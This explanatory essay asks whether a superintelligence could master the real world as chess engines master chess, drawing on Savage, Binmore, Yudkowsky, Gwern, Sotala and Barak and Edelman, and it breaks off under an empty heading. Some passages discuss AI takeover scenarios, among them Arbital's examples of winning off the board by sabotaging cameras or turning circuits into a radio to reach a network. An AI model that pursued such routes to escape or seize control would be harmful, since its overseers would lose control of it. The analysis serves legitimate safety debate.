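# Superhuman intelligence and the limits of modelling the world

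## What a complete world model is, and what it means to be blindsided

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually pictured as a computer system, that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Writers disagree about how far such a mind could foresee events. Some expect it to handle business, science and war much as chess programs handle chess, where they beat every human player. Others expect it to run into events it never thought of, however much computing power it has.

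Such events are familiar on a small scale. A family planning a picnic checks the weather forecast, allows for traffic, packs an umbrella, and arrives to find that a film crew has closed the park. The family made no mistake about the possibilities it considered, but a film crew was not among them, and more careful thought about rain would not have added it. The dispute is about whether a far better mind would still miss possibilities of this sort, and how much that would harm it.

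### What makes a game well studied

Chess, the usual example of machine mastery, is a *well-studied game*, meaning a contest with fixed rules, a closed list of moves and a clear result, which players can replay exactly as often as they like. In chess, both players also see the whole position. Exact replay allows a program to improve by playing against itself. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out that a program that wins on a digital board has won the real game, but that driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving on a street.

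The features drop away unevenly as one moves from games to the rest of life.

| | Fixed rules | Closed list of moves | Everything in view | Clear result | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Poker | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Driving | partly | no | no | mostly | only in simulation |
| War | hardly any | no | no | often disputed | no |

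Chess differs from tic-tac-toe only in size. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a superintelligence could hardly do better, as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) observes. In chess, nobody can follow every line to its end, and skill lies largely in judging which lines deserve attention. Poker hides some of the cards, but the deck still has fifty-two, and a player can list every hand an opponent might have.

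Driving has no complete list of what can happen. Traffic law is fixed, but other drivers break it, and a police officer may wave cars through a red light. A simulator has to predict the officer's decisions as well as the movement of his arm. Understanding AI argues that no system can deduce the important facts in a war, such as troop positions, morale and the other side's secret weapons, from first principles. Governments also can't stage practice invasions to collect data.

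Even chess is a well-studied game only while everyone plays by its rules. In *Logical game*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes "logical" chess, where the board and two players are the whole universe and the rules are its laws of physics, from chess in an actual room, where a player can bribe or drug the opponent, or move the pieces when the opponent isn't looking. He calls the real-world version a *rich domain*, a setting whose options are too many and too irregular for us to search or to bound. Chess engines have mastered logical chess, but even the best engine can't respond to someone unplugging it.

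### Laplace's intellect and Savage's small worlds

A *world model* is whatever a mind uses to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. It may be a set of equations, a trained neural network or a cook's habitual expectations. A *complete world model* includes every event that matters among its possibilities and gives each one a sound probability. Probabilities are sound, roughly, if about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen.

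The best-known description of a complete world model comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. He imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse it all. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves as lawfully as a planet, and that the difference between them comes from our ignorance. He thought human achievements in astronomy gave a faint idea of such an intellect. The mathematician Clairaut, for example, had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted that it would next pass the sun around the start of April 1759. Laplace considered this forecast borne out.

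Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the forces and positions in nature and can analyse them. Computing power supplies only the analysis. Knowledge of the forces and positions has to come from elsewhere, and measurements of position always carry some error. Under *chaos*, where tiny differences in starting conditions grow into large differences in outcome, those errors grow until a forecast reaches its *forecast horizon*, the time beyond which it does no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average.

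A complete world model can leave outcomes uncertain, unlike the perfect prediction Laplace imagined. Someone who knows which cards are in a deck and the correct odds of drawing each one has a complete model of the deal, even though they can't name the next card.

The vocabulary for this comes largely from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). In his scheme, the world is whatever a person is concerned about, a *state* is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant, and an *event* is a set of states. If the world is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, it has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve of them. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state, so a person must specify the states before comparing acts in Savage's way. A related term is *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds among which a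 reasoner divides its belief. The reasoner gives no belief to possibilities outside the class, whatever the evidence.

Savage summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, this would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of his life, in every state the world might be in, and choose one today. Savage called this ridiculous because people can't do anything like it. He said we can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess on those terms. Instead, people isolate a *small world*, a problem so limited that they can consider every outcome before acting, and leave other decisions until they arise. He admitted that he had no general rule for deciding what a small world should include.

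Savage himself called the whole the "grand world". The economist Ken Binmore draws from him the contrast with *large worlds*, where nobody can list every outcome. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a large world as one with bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them.

Savage's remark about chess seems to conflict with Binmore (2017), *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, which counts a game as a small world almost by definition. Both are partly right. Nobody can write out the list of all chess games, but the rules generate that list, and nothing outside it can happen. An engine that has examined a minute fraction of the possible positions can therefore still represent any position that turns up. A picnic is different from chess because nobody has rules that generate everything that can happen to it.

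Small worlds also leave out events that affect how much an outcome is worth. Savage describes a man, Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. These seem to be three sure things, but each is a gamble in the larger world. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, either car is a mistake if illness in the family brings on a financial emergency, and inflation would make almost any durable purchase look wise.

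Savage showed that a person can be perfectly consistent inside a small world and still get the odds wrong by the standard of the larger one. To put invented numbers on it: Jones thinks rain and sun equally likely tomorrow, and he chooses among bets that pay out in a day's use of a convertible, which he values at 1 in rain and 3 in sun. His choices will look exactly as if he gave rain a probability of

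(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.25.

Nothing in the person's bets reveals the fault. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled in this way, but he could find no workable test that did not rely on the larger world, and he took that as a reason for caution.

### Three ways to be surprised by an egg

Savage's most useful example is a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth is still unbroken. The cook can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage's table has two columns, one for a good egg and one for a rotten egg. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five, while using the saucer protects them but leaves a saucer to wash.

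Suppose the cook knows that one in a hundred eggs from this shop is rotten, breaks the egg into the bowl, and finds that it is rotten. The cook was unlucky, but the odds were known, so nothing in the cook's model needs to change. The decision may also have been sensible. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing five eggs is an average loss of a twentieth of an egg, which many people would accept to avoid washing a saucer.

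Now suppose the eggs have sat beside the stove for weeks and one in five is now rotten, but the cook still thinks it's one in a hundred. The cook has wrongly judged an outcome unlikely. The table has the right columns but the wrong probability, and the average loss has risen to a whole egg. The cook could correct the probability by cracking a few more eggs from the same box.

Finally, the egg turns out to be hard-boiled, and the table has no column for that. This is an *unmodelled contingency*, a possibility that the world model leaves out entirely, rather than one it rates as unlikely. Savage knew that a real egg has many features besides being good or rotten, and his remedy was to add columns to the table. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the two states become four. Savage thought this worked quite generally. It does work for any doubt the cook has, but a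 cook who has never thought of boiled eggs won't know to add a column for them.

Binmore borrows the term "black swan" for an event that a person had not considered or had not thought relevant. After such an event happens, he proposes giving it a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the probability of the largest event in the old model that lies wholly inside the new one, and the upper is the probability of the smallest old event that wholly contains it. Suppose the old model distinguishes only sound eggs from rotten ones, and the new event is that an egg is boiled. A sound or rotten egg may or may not be boiled, so neither "sound" nor "rotten" lies inside "boiled", and only the two together contain it. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1. Even if the model has the exact rate of rotten eggs, it gives no information about how often eggs are boiled.

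Binmore grants that experts would have done better before the credit crunch of 2007–2008 if they had tried harder, but he holds that large worlds are beyond our capacity to explore fully, and that nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. His examples are all human, so they don't show how much of the list a far larger mind could fill in.

After a surprise, people often cannot tell whether they had failed to imagine the event or had imagined it and put the odds too low. Someone who has just lost money in a crash will be inclined to call it unthinkable, even when others had thought of it and underestimated its probability.

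### Surprise, setback and defeat

A mind can be surprised and lose nothing. If the cook cracks the boiled egg over a saucer, the cook is surprised but can still make a five-egg omelette. If the cook cracks it hard over the bowl, bits of shell fall in and breakfast is ten minutes late. The cook has then been *blindsided*, which means set back by an unmodelled contingency, but has not been defeated, because there is still breakfast. Defeat means losing the goal, and it does not require surprise. A weak chess player may see checkmate coming three moves away and be unable to stop it.

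Whether a setback becomes a defeat depends partly on whether the planner has entered a *trap*, a state from which no later action can recover what was lost. A bowl of five good eggs spoiled by a rotten sixth is a small example. Savage's amended plan is to break the sixth egg into the bowl "and in case of disaster have toast", which doesn't recover the eggs but still provides breakfast.

The saucer is an example of a different strategy, *feedback*, which means correcting one's actions by repeated observation instead of relying on one long forecast. The cook uses the saucer to guard against rot, but it works just as well against the boiled egg, which the cook never considered. Arguing that a superintelligence would meet contingencies it hadn't modelled is therefore not enough to show that they would defeat it.

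### Thinking faster and thinking better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superhuman intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems very slow to it. A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, somewhat as people can do things that other animals cannot. A *collective superintelligence* is made up of many smaller intellects. Bostrom thinks that any of these forms could eventually lead to the others.

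Speed gets a mind through a given list of possibilities sooner and leaves it more time to react when something goes wrong. It does not obviously make the list longer, but a cook with a century to think about one egg might realise that it could be hard-boiled, so the line between speed and quality is less sharp than it looks. Quality could mean drawing distinctions that no person would draw, and so having categories that we lack. Neither speed nor quality reveals what is inside a particular egg. Heninger and Johnson take the extreme case and define superintelligence as having any amount of cognitive ability or computing power, subject only to the laws of physics. This definition is useful for finding limits, because any limit on such a mind also applies to every lesser one.

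Three positions divide the field. The first is that the world is ultimately a larger game. Isaac King, a reader whose comment Understanding AI discusses, argues that physics, like chess, has fairly simple rules, and that the real difference is the number of moves. The second is that some events that matter will always fall outside a mind's model or beyond its power to predict, so even a superintelligence will sometimes be surprised. The third is that a mind can learn about the world only as fast as observation and experiment supply the facts. Genewein and colleagues touch on this constraint when they include a maximum data efficiency among the limits on any intelligent system.

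## The case that a superhuman mind could master the world as engines have mastered chess

Writers who expect a superintelligence to master the world claim that it would judge situations better than its opponents, not that it would foresee everything. A chess engine can't calculate from the first move how a game will end, and its opponent often plays moves other than the ones it rated best. It still wins because it misjudges positions less often than its opponent. On this view, a mind that understood business, science or war better than people do would win in the same way, and events that surprised it would surprise its opponents more.

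### Why a wider world might favour the stronger side

Yudkowsky starts from the idea of a rich domain, such as chess played in an actual room. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, but the novice is safer in the room, because the program won't knock over the pieces.

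However, the novice may not be that safe. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry on a website where Yudkowsky published many of these ideas, lists ways to win off the board besides bribes and drugs. A player might sabotage the cameras to make the opponent seem to have cheated. A program might make badly designed circuits act as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network. Or a player might get whatever winning was supposed to bring in an entirely different way.

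According to the argument from richness, greater intelligence is a bigger advantage when there are more options. Everyone in a contest overlooks some options, but the abler side overlooks fewer and chooses better among those it finds. With more options, the weaker side has more to miss. A superhuman mind has no advantage over a careful child at tic-tac-toe but a large one at chess, and by this reasoning it would have an even larger one in the world at large. Yudkowsky therefore expects the world's irregularity, which critics cite as an obstacle for a superintelligence, to hinder mainly its opponents.

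Some of the options may depend on facts that the weaker side doesn't know. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion article, gives the example of a person in the tenth century who wants to cool a house. They might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but not of an air conditioner. Even an exact blueprint wouldn't help, because nobody at the time knew how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. An agent is *strongly uncontainable* if it has strategies that we wouldn't expect to work even if someone described them to us.

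The same article gives reasons to think that any agent has limits. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry so precisely that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Arbital adds that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, but that an AI could hardly use this effect.

Uncontainability describes how well we can model the agent. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent can be hard for us to model without being good at modelling the world. A program that is less competent than a person overall may still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle. A superintelligence would also be acting in a rich domain, and if no mind can list every option, it would miss some too. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that these gaps would hurt it less than its opponents' gaps would hurt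 them.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would succeed even if we can't predict what it would do. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses the chess engine Stockfish 17 as an example. We can't predict Stockfish's moves, since that would require us to play at least as well as it does, but "it's easy to predict that it will win". They expect the same of AI systems that act in the world. As a system gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

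*Vingean uncertainty* is named after this state of mind. The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. The article argues that we can still know something about minds smarter than our own. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't foresee its exact moves, but they knew that it would steer the board toward winning positions.

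Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. Imagine a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your own probabilities. You forecast each move the same way for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, you have probably missed something good about it, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

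You can hold these beliefs together only because you can't trace every line of play. The rules of chess determine what follows from each move, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that neither people nor Stockfish have worked out all the consequences. They describe a stronger player as one who knows more of them. A surprising move by a stronger player is therefore evidence about the position as well as the player.

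The argument doesn't apply to games like tic-tac-toe, where superhuman play is impossible. In larger domains, it shows that someone can reasonably forecast a defeat without describing how it would happen, but they still need a separate reason to think one side is stronger.

### Steep costs and small advantages

Critics have also argued that the computation needed to solve problems grows too quickly for extra intelligence to matter much. The writer Ramez Naam held that the difficulty of interesting real-world problems grows much faster than their size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, and twenty allow about 60 quadrillion. If a computer can only just check every trip through twenty cities, one a thousand times faster can manage twenty-two.

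The essayist Gwern sets out the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The argument is that most tasks that matter are of this hard kind, and that an agent can solve hard tasks only when they are small. If so, the best agent would solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earn slightly greater rewards, and have little effect in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he thinks every premise is questionable or false.

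One weakness is that large amounts of computation are usually needed only for exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may navigate less well than a human worker, but its owners can paint lines on the floor so that it can always locate itself, which makes a small part of the world more like a well-studied game. Gwern also quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall control the unstable processes and predict the stable ones.

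The weakness that matters most here is the assumption that small advantages have small effects. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. In chess, a slight advantage in choosing each move leads to almost certain victory. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top engine in 2016. Under the Elo system, which converts rating differences into expected results, Komodo's expected score per game is

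1 / (1 + 10<sup>(2882 − 3358)/400</sup>) = 0.94.

Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game, so Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The match figure is approximate because an expected score counts a draw as half a win, but the better player's advantage still accumulates over repeated games.

In *Complexity no bar to AI*, Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, despite many exceptions. Both can be right, because some tasks can need so much computation that they are very hard for every agent, while one agent is still far ahead of another.

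The essay also includes a fable about two worms, which debate whether a creature with far more neurons than their 302 could do anything that worms can't. The sceptic argues that a bigger brain would add little, since mazes get exponentially harder as they grow. A week later, a property developer takes over the farm, and a steamroller flattens the mound they live in. The worms had argued about mazes and bacteria, and neither had considered the possibility of a housing development.

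### A contest with outside events

An invented contest, which none of these writers uses, shows how far a small advantage can go and what might cancel it. Two sides hold ten units each and stake one unit a round until one side has all twenty. The stronger side wins 55% of the rounds. Its chance of taking everything is

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)<sup>10</sup>) = 0.88.

Now suppose that each round also carries a 1% chance that an event outside the stronger side's world model ruins it completely. Its chance of taking everything falls to 46%. The drop is so large because a small advantage takes many rounds to produce a win. Without such events, the contest lasts about 76 rounds on average, and the chance of getting through 76 rounds without one is only about 47%.

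The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Version of the contest | Chance that the stronger side takes everything |
|---|---|
| Wins 55% of rounds, no outside events | 88% |
| 1% chance of ruin each round, stronger side only | 46% |
| As above, but the event costs one unit | 86% |
| Each side has its own 1% chance of ruin each round | 62% |
| Stronger side wins 75% of rounds and alone risks ruin | 82% |

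Someone who expects a superintelligence to win would first object that this argument exposes only the superintelligence to events it hasn't modelled. People face such events too, and presumably more of them. A second objection is that most surprises do some damage without being fatal. A third is that a mind far above ours would win many more than 55% of the rounds, which would also end the contest sooner. At 75%, it lasts about twenty rounds, which leaves less time for anything to go wrong.

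Yudkowsky makes fun of the appeal to outside events in a short story from November 2025, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, insists that the local champion can't truly be better than he is, because a car could run the champion over. A young woman called Tessa replies, "Usually, in the real world, a car does not run me over." Accidents can happen to either player, and they don't cancel the difference in skill.

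The other camp would dispute different assumptions. Nobody can check the 1% figure, because a mind cannot count the kinds of event that its model leaves out. The rounds may not be independent, because a mind that lacks an important idea may go wrong in round after round for the same reason. Stakes can also be large. If each side staked all ten units on a single round, the stronger side would win only 55% of the time, even with no outside events. A war or the launch of a dangerous technology may be closer to that single round than to a long series of small ones.

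Independence could also fail in a way that helps the stronger side. A mind that survives its first surprise can learn from it, which makes the next one less likely or less harmful. The invented contest leaves out learning, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

### How much room there is above human experts

How often events would surprise a better mind depends partly on how much better than people any mind could be at predicting them. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, uses research on human expertise to examine this question. He accepts that prediction has real limits, because noise builds up in long forecasts and, for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth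 century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which seems impossible to know.

The fact that prediction has limits doesn't mean that people are close to reaching them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a body can supply. Sotala sees no obvious reason why the benefits of extra intelligence should run out at the level set by those biological constraints.

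Some of Sotala's evidence comes from "superforecasters", the best participants in a large forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project. They forecast events 300 days away more accurately than other participants forecast events 100 days away. Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, which suggests that prediction can improve a good deal without an enormous increase in computation. But because the comparison is between people, we can't tell from it how far the improvement would continue.

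People tend to handle about three causes and six steps in a mental simulation. One professor forecast fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor did not foresee that the government would be more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had announced. An AI system could run much larger simulations and add such a factor afterwards, as Savage's cook could add a column to the table.

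Sotala's review also shows where expertise develops. Weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but an analyst may never find out. Kahneman and Klein add that expertise can develop only where there are stable relationships between the signs an expert can see and what happens next. They think poker and warfare meet this condition despite their uncertainty, because the best moves reliably improve the odds.

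Whether a domain has useful signs depends partly on who is looking. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters better signs to use. Sotala suggests that a more capable mind might likewise find patterns in domains that seem unpredictable to us, and might learn them from less data. Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" takes this idea to an extreme. But Sotala notes that a simulation of people, unlike a simulated game of chess, is only as good as the program's current model of them, and checking that model requires outside data. He thinks the huge record of social life online could supply much of it.

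Even experts with an incomplete model can sometimes tell that something is wrong, because what they see doesn't match what the model leads them to expect. Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The lieutenant didn't suspect that the house had a basement, where the main fire was burning. But the water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left.

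Sotala applies similar reasoning to rare, world-changing events. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner say such forecasters could predict what would follow, such as whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. This is a judgement rather than a tested result, because the tournament began about a decade after the attacks. Sotala concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out a fairly rapid rise in its real-world capabilities.

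### From a record of games to a claim about the world

Confidence in Stockfish comes from a long record of games. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, gives some of the early history. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 in a match, 4.5–1.5, but lost one game. In 1988, programs beat two grandmasters. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, as Arbital's *Deep Blue* records, and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 the next year.

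During those decades everyone knew the rules of chess, and the programmers knew how their programs chose moves. Well-informed people still disagreed about who would win, and only the games settled it. Later engines have ratings based on many more games. But people have beaten engines that started without a piece, and have found positions that strong Go programs handle badly.

Nobody has seen a superhuman mind compete with humanity even once, and the contest couldn't be repeated from the same starting point, so we have no record comparable to the one in chess. The Stockfish argument is therefore conditional. If a mind steers the world better than we do, we should expect it to reach its goals even though we can't guess how. We need separate evidence to judge whether greater thinking power would make a mind better at steering the world by anything like the margin in chess.

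The closest precedent for a superhuman mind mastering the world is what humans have done to other species. Gwern notes that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and that despite diminishing returns they now control the Earth and have driven countless species to extinction. This is strong evidence that greater intelligence can bring great power in a rich domain, though it doesn't guarantee winning every contest. Cockroaches, which Gwern calls "frustratingly tough", have about a million neurons, and people, with 86,000 times as many, still haven't managed to keep them out of their kitchens.

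The comparison between the tenth and twentieth centuries supports the case less than it seems to. *Strong uncontainability* itself points out that the people of both centuries belonged to the same species. The inventors of air conditioning had much the same brains as their ancestors, but they had centuries of accumulated observation and experiment to draw on. The example shows what people can do with more knowledge, but not how quickly a better brain could acquire it.

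Yudkowsky's story shows that the comparison with chess also assumes that players can be ranked by overall strength and that a weaker player knows nothing that would help a stronger one. Tessa explains that an Elo rating is useful because, if one player usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. She says this didn't have to be true, but observation shows that it is. Her opponent Humman thinks that every strong player has different strengths, and he offers to team up with Mr. Assi, a visiting master who has just beaten him. Assi declines because he is sure that Humman knows many things he doesn't, but none that would help in a serious game of chess, since the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth".

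Outside chess, what Humman knows and Assi doesn't could decide a contest. Tessa answers that a superintelligence could absorb the whole scientific literature in an hour and split into a thousand copies that share everything they learn. That would give it a vast amount of what people already know, but it would still need a way to find out what nobody has recorded, such as a rival's plans for next week.

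## The case that events outside any model limit foresight

Critics of the comparison with chess point to two kinds of ignorance besides the ordinary kind, in which a planner doesn't know a rival's plans for next week but knows what to ask. Some questions are easy to ask, but extra thought answers them hardly better than a rule of thumb does. A roulette player, for example, can list every outcome but gains nothing by being clever. Other questions don't occur to anyone until the event has happened, even if they would have been easy to answer. Similarly, a cook can easily detect a boiled egg by spinning it, but only if the cook thinks to check. Someone can accept either point without the other.

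### Diminishing returns at long range

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that better information processing helps less the further ahead one has to look. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But to take control from humanity, an AI system with long-term goals would have to be much better at long-range strategy than people who have AI tools of their own, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it would be.

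They illustrate the argument with a cartoon graph of how forecasting changes as a forecaster looks further ahead. The error of the best possible forecast rises until it levels off at the error of some simple baseline, such as an average. The skill required rises at first, because forecasting next week takes more data and computation than forecasting tomorrow. It drops past the forecast horizon, where the error levels off, because anyone can look up an average. They cite the weather, where heavy computation improves forecasts for days to weeks ahead, and they think economic forecasts behave similarly.

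To see why the error levels off, suppose that each day a quantity keeps 90% of its distance from its average and then receives a random push. A forecaster who knows this rule and today's exact value can explain at most 0.9<sup>2*h*</sup> of the variation *h* days ahead. If the quantity keeps 99% instead, the limit is 0.99<sup>2*h*</sup>.

| Days ahead | Most that any forecast can explain, if 90% carries over | The same, if 99% carries over |
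|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 100 | almost nothing | 13% |

More computing power can't raise these figures, because the pushes are random. The figures in both columns fall as the graph suggests, but at 20 days a good forecaster has almost no advantage in one column and a large advantage in the other. A model this simple can't show which column a company or a war resembles.

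### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI in setting its strategy. In the first, AI systems advise a human chief executive by simulating the effects of a decision and explaining how it would improve something measurable. They might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive makes the decision and can check the results. In the second, an AI system runs the company by a long-term strategy that nobody can summarise, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The strategy works only if the company sticks to it, so the board has to follow it blindly.

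The pair see little or no evidence that such blind strategies would work, because the world is too unpredictable for long chains of moves and countermoves. A company would therefore lose little by having a human in charge. They accept that an AI executive might instead have a superhuman gut feeling, but they see nothing in the successes of deep learning to suggest this.

This comparison leaves out an AI executive that works as human executives do, by choosing a sensible next step, watching what happens and choosing again. If it judged each step slightly better than its rivals did, its advantage could accumulate, as it does for Gwern's chess engines, without anyone having to predict moves years ahead. A human executive could copy every step that an equally good adviser recommended, but would then contribute very little.

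Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, presumably because the human would now be superfluous. Business is less predictable than chess, so human executives may stay useful for longer, but the chess teams' early success was a poor guide to how long people would stay useful in chess.

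A reader questioned the essay's distinction between short-term and long-term work. Barak and Edelman count scientists and engineers as short-term workers because others can judge a paper or a bridge on its own merits. The reader objected that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, when the outline's usefulness was far from obvious. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. If science also needs long-term strategy, then either AI will be weaker at science than Barak and Edelman expect, or its advantage will extend to longer-term work.

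### Evidence from Swedish army tests

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched Swedish men's scores on army enlistment tests to their later occupations. Almost all of the men took the tests at 18 or 19. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5, and each point is half a standard deviation.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Leadership score |
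|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 |

Barak and Edelman infer that cognitive skill matters less in jobs with longer horizons. They argue that if it were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population in cognitive skill, about three standard deviations above the mean.

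Their table omits the leadership scores, which psychologists gave after interviewing the men about qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability. The heads of large companies score highest on leadership. Dal Bó and colleagues find it unsurprising that those who lead organisations are slightly less clever than academics but better leaders. Heninger makes a similar reply in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). If intelligence trades off against something else executives need, such as charisma, that would explain the figures without any appeal to time horizons.

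A calculation shows how little the averages reveal. Suppose that success as an executive depends equally on sixteen unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and that boards unerringly choose the best 0.1% of people overall. The chosen group averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability, but only

3.37 / √16 = 0.84

standard deviations above it in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for large Swedish companies. Yet this example has no diminishing returns at all, since each extra unit of intelligence improves an executive as much as the one before. Someone ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in everything else would be more suitable than 99% of people.

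Cognitive scores also rise with company size. Barak and Edelman say that a horizon can be long in the number of people involved as well as in time, so their reasoning suggests that scores should fall as companies grow. But larger companies pay more and may attract more capable candidates, so this pattern isn't conclusive either.

A better source for this argument might be *Are CEOs born leaders?*, in which Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men. Noncognitive ability best predicted who would become a chief executive, and the median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. The researchers also followed executives who moved between companies. Cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at 18 explained little of the difference that each executive made to a company's policies and performance. This finding is more relevant to the argument because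 it concerns results rather than appointments. But all these executives were within the human range, so we can't infer from their records what a much larger difference in ability would do.

### Reinforcement learning since 2022

Barak and Edelman also relied on the state of AI when they wrote. They said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to a chosen result, had achieved "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances in deep learning had come from other methods. Those remarks are out of date. Reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) much better at mathematics and programming, and it is now a standard part of training leading models.

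Their theoretical point about long tasks has held up better. If a system earns a reward only at the end, and each step might lead to a dead end, its chance of earning anything shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, it gets through ten steps 60% of the time and a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time. The same formula applies to the newer systems, but they start from language models that already reach fewer dead ends. With a 0.1% chance per step, a system gets through a hundred steps about 90% of the time.

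The pair also pointed out that AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try a different move. Mathematics problems and programming tests also allow retries, but nobody can run a company for ten years and then start again from the same point. The recent successes of reinforcement learning therefore don't show that it can teach ten-year strategy.

### How much advantage would remain

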